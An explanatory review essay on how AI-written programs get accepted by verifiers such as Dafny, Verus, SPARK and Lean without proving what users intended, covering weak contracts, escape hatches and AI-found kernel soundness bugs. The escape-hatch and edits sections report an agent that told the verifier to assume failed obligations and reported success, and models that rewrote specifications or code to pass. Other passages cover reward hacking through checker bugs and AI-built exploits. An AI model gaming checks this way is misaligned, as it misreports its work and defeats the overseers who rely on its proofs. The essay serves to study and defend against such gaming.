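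## How AI-written code gets accepted without a meaningful proof

A program can pass a verifier that has no bugs and still not do what its user wanted. Language models now write verified programs in large numbers, and researchers who examined these programs have found three ways in which this happens. Suppose a model has written the faulty version of `Grow`, which returns 2x and so breaks its contract when x = 0. Dafny would accept the method in any of these cases:

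- The model uses an escape hatch, a documented language feature that makes a verifier accept a statement without proof. It simply declares that r > x holds at the end.
- The contract is missing or weak. With no postcondition, or with one that asks only for r ≥ x, the method passes without any trick.
- The model edits something that was supposed to stay fixed. If it changes the precondition to x ≥ 1, the proof succeeds because 2x is greater than x for every positive x, but the method no longer covers the input 0.

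In all of these cases the verifier works as its manual describes, so fixing soundness bugs would not help. Software can search for escape hatches and compare a file with the original, but recognising a weak contract requires knowing what the user wanted.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a typical "verified" result establishes. They reproduced Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and Dafny's compiler turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of short programming exercises. They then checked whether each accepted program had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to a function or predicate defined in a separate specification file.

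| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Generated programs that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

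On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination, but a version of `Grow` that always returned 0 would pass the same checks. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92% of the programs, but only 55% passed the tests.

The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from Li and colleagues, is a plausible cause of the missing postconditions. It did not ask for any, and its worked example is a method without one, followed by test cases. Dafny assumes during verification that these tests succeed and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting acceptance rates, not the pipeline. They did not try other prompts or model families, so their figures don't show how often a model would leave out a contract when asked for one.

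The 1.9% figure also needs careful interpretation because it comes from a check on names. A postcondition such as r == 2 * x specifies exactly what the method must return, but it fails the check because it uses no names from the specification file. A postcondition that names an always-true predicate from that file would pass. So a contract that fails the check isn't necessarily vacuous, despite the paper's title. The 94.7% figure doesn't depend on the name check and is the stronger result.

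In all three sets, programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. The model may have written postconditions mostly for harder problems, and the comparison did not control for difficulty.

### Contracts that leave out part of the task

The same researchers' own pipeline, VCG, is stricter. One agent writes the specification, another the code and a third the proof, and VCG rejects any component whose postcondition is not tied to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 programs in which every component passed. Of these, 124 programs in the first group (11.48%) and 229 in the second (14.82%) still failed tests hidden from the agents.

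Such failures could come from an incomplete contract, a mistranslation from Dafny to Rust, a faulty test or a time limit, and Vempaty and colleagues did not sort them by cause. Time limits can matter a great deal. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 250 competition problems for which they had already prepared Dafny specifications. The agent produced verified programs for 127 of the easy and medium problems, but 89 of these failed the original tests. The specifications did not cover speed, and all 89 programs ran out of time or memory. None returned a wrong answer, although a program that ran out of time might have returned one if it had finished.

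Testing the contract itself gives more direct evidence. A tester can turn a postcondition into a runnable check and see whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Vempaty and colleagues did this for the 1,316 programs in the larger Rust set that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, and compared the preconditions with reference versions. Only 535 (41%) passed all these checks. For most of the others, the code was probably right, but the contract did not match the task.

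*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a contract. A function is supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The model's contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but does not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract allows the answer [9]. Verus verified the function because it met this contract.

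Wang and colleagues examined 13,716 Verus programs with contracts written by language models. They tested each contract for triviality, ran it on examples of right and wrong behaviour, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the programs that Verus accepted passed all three checks. The examples alone revealed problems with the contracts in 23.6% of the accepted programs. The equivalence check is less conclusive, because Verus may fail to prove that equivalent contracts are equivalent.

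The reference contracts also had faults. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 references for review and labelled 36 as probably defective. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

Weak contracts also affect benchmarks that give the model the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. "Vericoding" means generating code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. At least one of the models tested succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

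They then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, at most about 125 in total. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Many of the weak Verus specifications were weak because translation had dropped something, while some in Lean had been weak from the start. In Dafny, models gave trivial solutions where a weak specification allowed them. These solutions met the specification as written but didn't do the intended task, and Bursuc and colleagues consider this correct behaviour.

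These percentages come from a small sample that includes only successes. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably rarer in the full benchmark than in this sample.

A specification can even describe a system that never does anything. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated public descriptions of distributed systems into Verus and had AI agents prove properties of them. For a protocol by which a group of computers elects a leader, an agent proved that no two computers lead at the same time. But the published description contained contradictory conditions that prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate, so the property was true only because there were never any leaders. A second agent, which reviewed the work, had noticed the contradictory conditions while rejecting the first agent's earlier claim that the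 property was false.

### What 49,280 proof obligations left out

The same problem is harder to see in larger projects, because a proof may cover some properties of the code thoroughly and others not at all. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in SPARK, including encryption routines, network protocols and a secure chat client. Philipp supervised the agents but wrote none of their code, contracts or proofs. GNATprove, the SPARK verifier, discharged 49,280 proof obligations for nearly 78,000 lines of code. About 5,000 of these were for a data structure that a person had written.

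For the standard hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange function called X25519, GNATprove proved that the code computes the results defined by a mathematical model. For every network protocol and every post-quantum scheme (encryption or signatures meant to withstand quantum computers), it proved only that the code runs without errors such as overflows or reads outside an array. This proof is valuable because such errors cause many security holes, but in two cases code proved free of them still computed the wrong thing.

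One defect was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's routine for encoding messages always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove discharged every obligation, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest size but failed those for the larger sizes. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. It could equally count as a missing contract, since GNATprove had proved only that this module had no run-time errors.

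The other defect was in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. When deriving the session keys, the agent put two inputs in the wrong order. GNATprove again discharged every proof obligation, because no contract stated the correct order. The opening exchange with another computer worked because it did not depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

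Contracts about results also don't cover timing. Code that computes the right result can still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run. Philipp tested timing with two separate tools and set up the process so that a failure in either one would block the agent's work.

Tests written by the agent would have been a weaker safeguard than OpenSSH or the official test values, because the agent can make the same wrong assumption in both the code and the test. Philipp did not audit these tests separately.

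Proofs of this kind now take little human time. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp presents this single comparison as an illustration, not a measurement. If it holds even roughly, people will have many more proofs to interpret, and they will learn little about what the proofs cover from the number of proof obligations.

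### Escape hatches and edits to the task

Philipp's agent also avoided proofs that it could not complete. In its first version of ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, it told GNATprove to assume the obligations that had failed, and reported success. Philipp noticed this on review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then stopped adding assumptions but excluded code from verification in many places.

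Escape hatches exist for good reasons. Strelbytska and colleagues explain that they let programmers state facts about hardware, libraries and other things outside the verified code. The main kinds are:

- an assumption, which the verifier takes as true from that point on;
- an axiom or admitted lemma, which is a general statement accepted without proof;
- a trusted function, whose contract callers may rely on although nobody has checked its body;
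- an exclusion, which tells the verifier to skip part of the program.

Philipp's software needed exclusions for network connections and the source of random numbers, so a complete ban on exclusions would not have worked. Philipp still relies on instructions and human review to tell a necessary exclusion from an evasion.

Edits to the task are at least as common in some settings. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes using language models to generate 6.9 million verified Verus programs as training data. The models cheated most often by changing the specification. In one case, a model turned the postconditions into preconditions, so the method could assume everything it was supposed to prove. Small models were especially prone to cheating. Keeping such programs in the training data would have taught models to cheat more and more.

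Some models also inserted a loop that never ends, so the method never reaches its postcondition. In tests by Losavio and colleagues, Boogie accepted programs that never end for the same reason. Verus has since started to require an argument that every loop ends.

A model can also change the program instead of the specification. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) uses DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with their invariants and assertions removed. A model is supposed to put them back without changing anything else. Models usually rewrite the whole file, so they sometimes alter the code, for instance by giving a variable a different starting value. The proof may then be valid, but for a different program. Banerjee and colleagues say that such cheating inflated some earlier published results, but do not say by how much.

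None of these studies measured how often models cheat across ordinary projects, but the rate can be high in individual cases. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software in Lean, reports one run with 53 specifications. The grader accepted 25 of the proofs and rejected the other 28 as shortcuts.

### Checks that projects now add

Comparing the submitted program with the original exposes most edits. Banerjee and colleagues use Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from a submitted program, and require the rest to match the original exactly. The Verus training-data project compares each function's specification with the original. Breen and colleagues check that every original precondition and postcondition is still there, so the agent can add contracts for helper methods. This check alone would miss an added precondition that excludes difficult inputs, so their final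 scoring also requires the given specification to be unchanged.

Some projects avoid the comparison by controlling what the model can return. When testing different models, Strelbytska and colleagues accept only the proof body and insert it into a fresh copy of the task. Vero's grader similarly restores everything the agent wasn't allowed to change.

The usual approach to escape hatches is to allow those already in the task and reject new ones. Bursuc and colleagues check for a list of known patterns, which they extend with those they find in experiments. Strelbytska and colleagues extended an existing comparison tool because it deliberately ignored the inside of proofs, where an agent could hide an assumption. They also run the agent, its reviewer and the checks under separate user accounts so the agent can't approve its own work.

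These checks matter more when a verifier's verdict is used to train a model, because training then rewards whatever the verifier accepts. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that puts honesty above acceptance. A submission earns between 0 and 1 point for the share of the required obligations it proves, and 2 more if the whole program verifies. A submission that changes the specification loses 1 point and can't receive the bonus. Using an escape hatch deducts 3 points, which leaves the model worse off than if it had submitted nothing (−1.5 points). The obligations are fixed in advance, so the model can't raise its score by writing easy ones of its own. After training with this reward, a model solved 93.5% of unseen DafnyBench programming tasks, up from 66.1%.

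These measures help only if the specification is already correct. If it is weak, an exact comparison preserves the weakness. Several projects therefore use a second language model to look for trivial contracts, which can help but doesn't prove that the contracts are adequate. Others run contracts on examples, as Wang and colleagues did. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark of 581 specification-writing tasks, does this by compiling the specifications into ordinary Rust checks. Examples can expose a wrong contract, but only in cases that someone thought to include.

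Even a precise and correct theorem may cover less than people assume. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that a library may be labeled "verified" when its theorem covers only one sequence of calls. A user who calls the same functions in another order has no guarantee, although the proof is sound and nobody has cheated.

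## Soundness bugs in proof assistants found with AI

The evasions described so far would work even on a verifier with no bugs. An AI system might also get a faulty program accepted by finding and exploiting a bug in the verifier. The closest public evidence on whether AI systems can do this comes from proof assistants, which check proofs written out in full detail by a person or an AI system.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) should be less likely than Dafny to accept a false claim, because they don't have to rely on an SMT solver. The user supplies the proof, often with help from software, and a small component called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in the system should not let a false theorem through.

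If the kernel has a soundness bug, however, more than one theorem may be affected. Testers usually demonstrate such a bug with a "proof of False", where False is a statement that can never be true. Suppose a kernel has accepted both a statement A and its opposite, "not A". Because A is true, "A or B" is true for any B. But A is also false, so B must be true. B can be a famous conjecture, the opposite of that conjecture, or the claim that a faulty program meets its contract. Contradictory background axioms have the same effect in Dafny.

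In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False and found seven in Rocq and none in the official version of Lean. One failed search is weak evidence that a kernel is sound. By the end of July, two people working with AI had found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel too.

### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Extensive searches have found no counterexample.

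On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who created both Lean and Z3. The proof did not contain `sorry`, the keyword that Lean authors use to skip a step. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

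On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. They released a corrected version the same day, as the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) record.

The bug was a missing type check in the kernel for some nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its values. It is nested if its definition uses the type inside another type, as when a tree stores its branches in a list of trees. In Lean, checking a proof amounts to checking types, so a missing check can let an invalid proof through. De Moura says the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

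Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the front end processes the source before anything reaches the kernel and makes the check that the kernel was missing. Some people therefore proposed stricter limits on what authors can do outside ordinary source code. De Moura considers this misguided. Lean's design treats the front end as untrusted, and an attacker can bypass it, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself.

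nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had left out. It accepted the proof because of a second, unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which nanoda's current version no longer had. Kumar's repository had passed a version that was a week old. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a translation of the original. SMT solvers that share an error defeat differential testing in the same way.

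A single proof exploited unrelated bugs in two checkers, which looks like a remarkable coincidence. Kumar believes the timing was accidental but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models capable of finding them had just become available.

By one account, Kumar knew that the Collatz proof was invalid and published it as a tongue-in-cheek part of a company launch. The company uses Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that has been formally proved correct. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar describe that work in *Candle*. Kumar would therefore have had a reason to show that an unverified kernel can fail. According to the same account, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

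The official release notes are consistent with this account, since they credit Kumar with discovering the bug and demonstrating that one proof could exploit both checkers. The case therefore suggests that someone who wants an invalid proof accepted can, with AI help, get it past two separately written checkers. It is poor evidence that AI systems deceive the people they work for. How much of the work the model did remains unclear.

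### Further searches of Lean's kernel

The Collatz bug was the second that Lean's developers fixed that week. On 22 July they had released a fix for #14484, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them look for more bugs, first with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and later with other internal models.

The developers sort these bugs partly by whether they affect Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from sources that may be dishonest. Comparator runs the submitted code in isolation, exports the finished proof and compares it with a trusted statement of the theorem. The table covers the bugs they fixed in less than eight weeks.

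| Fix released (2026) | Found by | Component | Kind of error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July (#14484) | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernel | Missing check on one kind of definition | Lean could accept a false theorem; Comparator users were safe |
| 28 July (#14576) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Kernel | Missing type check for nested inductive types | Lean could accept a false theorem, even with Comparator |
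| 10 August | Selsam, with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | Kernel and module system | Six mistakes: three soundness bugs, one possible soundness bug, two others | One of the soundness bugs affected Comparator users |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Kernel (two bugs) and runtime (one) | Inconsistent answers from a cache; a missing rejection; an overflowing counter | Each allowed a proof of False |

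That makes eight confirmed soundness bugs of varying severity, all fixed. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) play down Hulin's bug because an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The Collatz bug was worse because Comparator's isolation did not stop it.

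Three of Selsam's first six findings were soundness bugs, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). That is a larger share than in the latest fuzzing campaigns on SMT solvers, but six findings is a small sample, and Selsam targeted the component where an error is most likely to be a soundness bug.

AI systems can exploit bugs as well as point out suspicious code. After the faulty cache, one of the September bugs, was reported, an OpenAI agent turned it into two distinct working exploits, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). nanoda rejected both, but it accepted the invalid proof that exploited the missing rejection.

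The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, outside the kernel's own code. The runtime manages memory for the kernel and other Lean programs, so the overflow could corrupt the data the kernel was working on. The same release dropped support for old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, because their bugs could make Lean unsound in rare cases. So even a proof assistant's trusted base includes code outside its kernel.

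Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames Lean's design for the Collatz bug. In the 1970s, Robin Milner showed how to protect a kernel without storing proofs, by using a programming language to ensure that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. Lean instead keeps the whole proof as an object for later checking. Paulson argues that only systems that store proofs this way seem to need so much machinery in the kernel, and that the bug was in that machinery.

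De Moura sees the stored proof as an advantage because it lets the kernel check a theorem in its own process, away from any code the author has written. Paulson replies to such arguments that storing proofs has not been worthwhile, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of Selsam's first findings. That doesn't quite answer Paulson, because the AI model had already found the mistakes. Paulson doesn't claim that the older design prevents all soundness bugs, and the essay mentions some in Isabelle, a proof assistant in Milner's tradition.

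### Compiled code and the runtime

A Lean proof can be wrong even when the kernel works as intended. Because Lean is also a programming language, many of its functions have both a logical definition, which proofs refer to, and compiled code, which runs faster. The two should always give the same result.

While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found a string function whose compiled version returned a different result from its logical definition in an extreme case. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) derives a contradiction from this mismatch, and uses it to give a very short “proof” of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

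The proof worked only because it used an optional feature that lets an author rely on the result of running compiled code, so this was not a kernel bug. Lean records the use of that feature as an extra axiom, which would have given anyone who listed the theorem's axioms good reason to be suspicious. A reader who looked only for error messages would have missed the problem.

The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and the disagreement between the two forms of the function within five days. This mistake could invalidate the proof itself, unlike the compiler bugs in Dafny, because its author had chosen to trust compiled code.

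Gopinathan, who reported the Collatz bug, had earlier tested how well lean-zip, a verified program written by AI agents, stands up to attack. Lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a common data compression library. De Moura's *Lean* (2026), a set of slides from March, presents lean-zip as proved correct "For every possible input."

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This would also hold for a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged, so lean-zip's other proofs and its success on a test suite are needed to show that it does the intended job.

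Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, set a Claude agent to attack the program. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and the documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, which came to 105.8 million runs, and also examined the code with other tools. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

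- Lean's runtime contained a buffer overflow, which means that a program could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The cause was an error in calculating how much memory an array needs. The bug was in every version of Lean released up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.
- lean-zip's archive reader did not check a size before using it, so a malicious file could make the program run out of memory and stop. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about this part. Gopinathan mentions no fix for it.

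Gopinathan compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which the fuzzer Csmith found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The clean result for lean-zip's verified code is impressive, but the proofs may deserve only part of the credit. The agent's tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's type system already prevents, so an unverified Lean program might also have done well. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, credited the type system. Checking whether the proofs had prevented wrong output would have required a different test, such as comparing lean-zip's output with zlib's.

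### Fast repairs, untrusted authors

These cases can be read as reassuring, because people found and reported the bugs, and the developers had fixes for the most urgent ones within hours. After the Collatz case, the developers also added the exploit to a public set of tests for Lean checkers and made the kernel enforce a broader rule about nested types. AI helped with the defence too, since a search that OpenAI ran with Lean's developers found most of the soundness bugs in the table.

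Users are exposed to a bug before it is reported as well as while it awaits repair. The runtime overflow and the string bug had been in every stable release until someone noticed them. One round of fixes also left other soundness bugs in place. Selsam's first search found three, and the second found three more.

How worrying these bugs are depends on who writes the proofs. According to Lean's notes on the September bugs, all three require deliberately constructed input, and they matter for people who check proofs from an untrusted source, not for those who check only their own. The danger to a mathematician working alone is therefore very small. Much of Lean's reliability in practice has depended on authors who want a correct proof and would hardly ever write such input by accident.

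An AI system may search far more widely for anything that the checker accepts. Developers also use Lean to train models, so training can reward a model for exploiting a bug in the checker, which is a form of reward hacking. By October, de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) was describing AI agents as "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel, and announcing additional kernels as a safeguard.

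Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena argues that Lean code gives important information about whether a theorem is true, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first. By mid-November nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. Xena rejects both the view that the papers with Lean code must be right and the view that the code proves little because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems cheat.

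Two people who work with formal verification, Max and Thomas, have put money on how this will turn out. Max bets that, within a year of the wager's publication, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that meets all of these conditions:

- The proof attracts discussion on Lean's community forum, for example because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it.
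- It passes Comparator.
- It is flawed, either because the formal statement subtly fails to say what it should or because the proof exploits a bug or vulnerability in Lean.
- The flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover.

The loser will give $256 to a charity of the winner's choice. Max says the Collatz proof would not have counted, because reviewers could see that it was cheating.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with Max that there will be more soundness bugs and that some AI systems will exploit them. They disagree about whether experts would be fooled for two days. Max points to the pressure on companies to train models on proofs and the long record of models learning to cheat in training. Max also notes that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found all the Lean bugs on request or came across some while cheating.

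Thomas thinks a false proof would be hard to disguise. Experts can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel will probably look wrong in at least one of them. The faulty definition in the Collatz proof, for instance, produces an error when written as ordinary Lean source. Code that interferes with Lean's normal operation also tends to stand out.

The size of some proofs may be the best argument for Max's position. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and de Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million. Nobody can read that much code in 48 hours, so experts would depend on automated searches to decide where to look. Thomas, too, is more worried about a small exploit inside a very large proof than about a standalone one.

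Max could win without revealing a soundness bug, because the terms also cover a correct proof of the wrong statement, which is the same problem as a weak contract in Dafny. Thomas admits to having thought less about that possibility.

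## Could AI-written code be steered toward verifier bugs?

At a seminar in June 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, researchers debated whether it is worth fuzzing verifiers for bugs that no user has run into yet. John Regehr of the University of Utah argued that it is, and Donaldson argued that it isn't. According to the record by Christakis and colleagues, the case against fuzzing was that a verifier bug causes a severe failure only if all of these conditions hold:

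1. The verifier has a bug.
2. The program has a bug.
3. The verifier's bug hides the program's bug.
4. Nothing else, such as testing or code review, catches the program's bug.
5. The program's bug leads to a serious failure in the real world.

The opponents thought this combination unlikely, and mentioned a Dafny bug that seemed too much of an edge case to matter in practice. They also said that fuzzers need constant maintenance and that busy developers may not act on the results. In late 2026, after the debate, Donaldson was still "not fully sold" on the dangers, but acknowledged a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software.

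Fuzzing has already shown that the first condition holds, by finding soundness bugs in Z3, cvc5 and Dafny. The opponents gave no figures, but invented ones show how their argument works. Suppose that one program in ten violates its contract, that the verifier misses one such program in a million, that tests and reviews miss half of those, and that one in ten of the remaining faults is serious. That gives 5 serious failures per billion programs. The result is so low mainly because of the third condition, where the verifier is assumed to miss only one faulty program in a million.

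Supporters of fuzzing replied mainly that one fault in a verifier can affect many programs at once, and that systems such as Amazon's, which process billions of queries a day, depend on these tools. They also argued that the tools matter more as programmers replace testing with verification, a change that would weaken the protection in the fourth condition.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. With the invented figures above, going from 10,000 verified programs to 10 million would raise the expected number of serious failures from 0.00005 to 0.05, so volume alone would not defeat the opponents' argument. A process that made the two bugs coincide more often than they would by chance would be a bigger threat to it.

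### The five conditions with an AI author

The number of bugs in a verifier doesn't depend on who writes the programs it checks, but the second condition does. Current AI models write correct programs for many benchmark tasks. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a verified program for 97.6% of the DafnyBench test tasks that required both code and proof, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 92.7%. However, the models could send the verifier a new draft on each of up to 20 turns per task. A success may therefore follow a series of faulty drafts, and each one is another chance for the verifier to accept a faulty program by mistake.

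The way an agent produces these drafts affects the third condition. When a proof fails, the agent reads the error message and changes the code or annotations until the error disappears. This usually leads to a real proof, but the search would also end if the verifier wrongly accepted the program. Human programmers work this way too, but they make fewer attempts, and someone who knew that a program was wrong would be puzzled to see it pass.

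Agents have opposing effects on the fourth condition. Philipp warns that they write code faster than people can review it. Keles adds that people used to trust a claim such as "seL4 is a formally verified microkernel" partly because other researchers had reviewed the work and built on it, and even seL4 had bugs. With many more such claims, not all will get that scrutiny. But agents also make testing less work. Philipp's project ran 1,600 tests alongside its proofs.

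How serious a failure would be depends on what people verify. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) says that verification has so far protected a narrow set of critical components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. As proofs become easier to produce, people will probably verify more ordinary programs, where an error matters less. They will also verify new critical systems. For example, Donaldson's Keystone project aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a fault could expose one customer's data to another.

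### Accident, selection and intent

An AI-written program could benefit from a verifier bug in three ways, and the argument about improbability applies differently to each.

- Accident: the author makes a mistake, and the program happens to trigger a bug that hides it. An AI author writes more programs, so this may happen more often in total, but there is no obvious reason why any one program should be much more likely to trigger a bug.
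- Selection: a process makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes. Nobody involved needs to know that the verifier has a bug.
- Intent: a person or an AI system looks for a bug, or already knows of one, and writes a faulty program to exploit it.

The invented figure of one in a million is for faulty programs written without regard to the verifier's bugs. It no longer applies when the author tries to exploit those bugs deliberately, because the author then arranges the second and third conditions and can choose a fault with serious consequences. The main remaining obstacles are finding a usable bug and getting past the other checks.

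Selecting programs that pass the verifier can also steer code toward its bugs, though less obviously. Even if no attempt deliberately targets a bug, the programs that pass can be much less reliable than the verifier's error rate suggests.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a verifier accepts half of all correct attempts and rejects the rest because it is incomplete or the annotations are too weak. Suppose it also accepts one in a million wrong attempts, where "wrong" means that the program violates its contract. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens to 100 million attempts at an easier task and at a very hard one.

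| | Half of all attempts are correct | One attempt in 10,000 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Correct attempts accepted | 25 million | 5,000 |
| Wrong attempts | 50 million | 99.99 million |
| Wrong attempts accepted | 50 | about 100 |
| Share of acceptances that are false | 2 in a million | about 2% |

The verifier is equally reliable in both cases, but the share of accepted programs that are incorrect is 10,000 times higher for the hard task because there are so few correct programs to accept.

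In general, let c be the share of attempts that are correct, a the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt, and e the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of acceptances that are false is

```
(1 − c)e / (ca + (1 − c)e)
```

For the hard task, c is 0.0001, a is 0.5 and e is 0.000001. Half of all acceptances would be false if c fell to about 0.000002.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, derives the same formula for a checker that accepts every correct answer. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts increases the chance that a program passes without making an accepted program more likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) expresses this as a ceiling on the accuracy of accepted answers, which would be about 98% for the hard task.

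The number of attempts still matters, because it determines which tasks produce an acceptance. The easier task needs four attempts on average, and the hard one needs nearly 20,000. A team that stops after 100 attempts will usually record the hard task as a failure, while one that keeps going will usually get an acceptance, with a 2% chance that it is false. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, a system for proving mathematical theorems in Lean, has run searches of this size, trying up to 25,600 candidates for its hardest problems.

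An average over many tasks can hide risk that is concentrated in a few of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a system that works on a mixture of easy and hard tasks and resamples when an imperfect checker rejects an answer. If there were 990 tasks like the easier one in the table and 10 like the hard one, each repeated until an answer passed, the expected number of false acceptances would be about 0.002 for all the easier tasks together and about 0.2 for the hard ones. The hard tasks would be 1% of the total but account for about 99% of the expected false acceptances.

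In the extreme case, no program can meet the contract, perhaps because it contains a mistake, so any acceptance is false. At the same error rate, 25,600 attempts would have about a 2.5% chance of producing a false acceptance. An agent told to keep trying until the proof succeeds could eventually report that its program meets such a contract.

How worrying this is depends on e, which nobody has measured for AI-written programs. If e were one in a billion, only about 2 in 100,000 acceptances of the hard task would be false. The study that found no false acceptances in Boogie is compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 220,000, and at that rate about 8% of acceptances of the hard task would be false. But the study's test programs were random and simple, so the rate for an agent's programs could be higher still.

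A single error rate is also a simplification, because a verifier bug affects only particular kinds of program. The risk may be zero for most tasks and much higher for a few. If an agent's usual mistake on some task happened to trigger a bug, the verifier would often accept incorrect code for that task. Repeating the check would not help, since the verifier would normally give the same answer for the same code.

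*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example of repeated checking with a checker whose verdicts vary. In it, 40% of answers are correct, and most of the wrong ones pass a check three times out of four. Accepting an answer that passes a single check gives 56% accuracy. Taking a majority vote over very many checks lowers this to 50%, because the wrong answers that usually pass a single check always pass the vote.

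### What models learn from automatic graders

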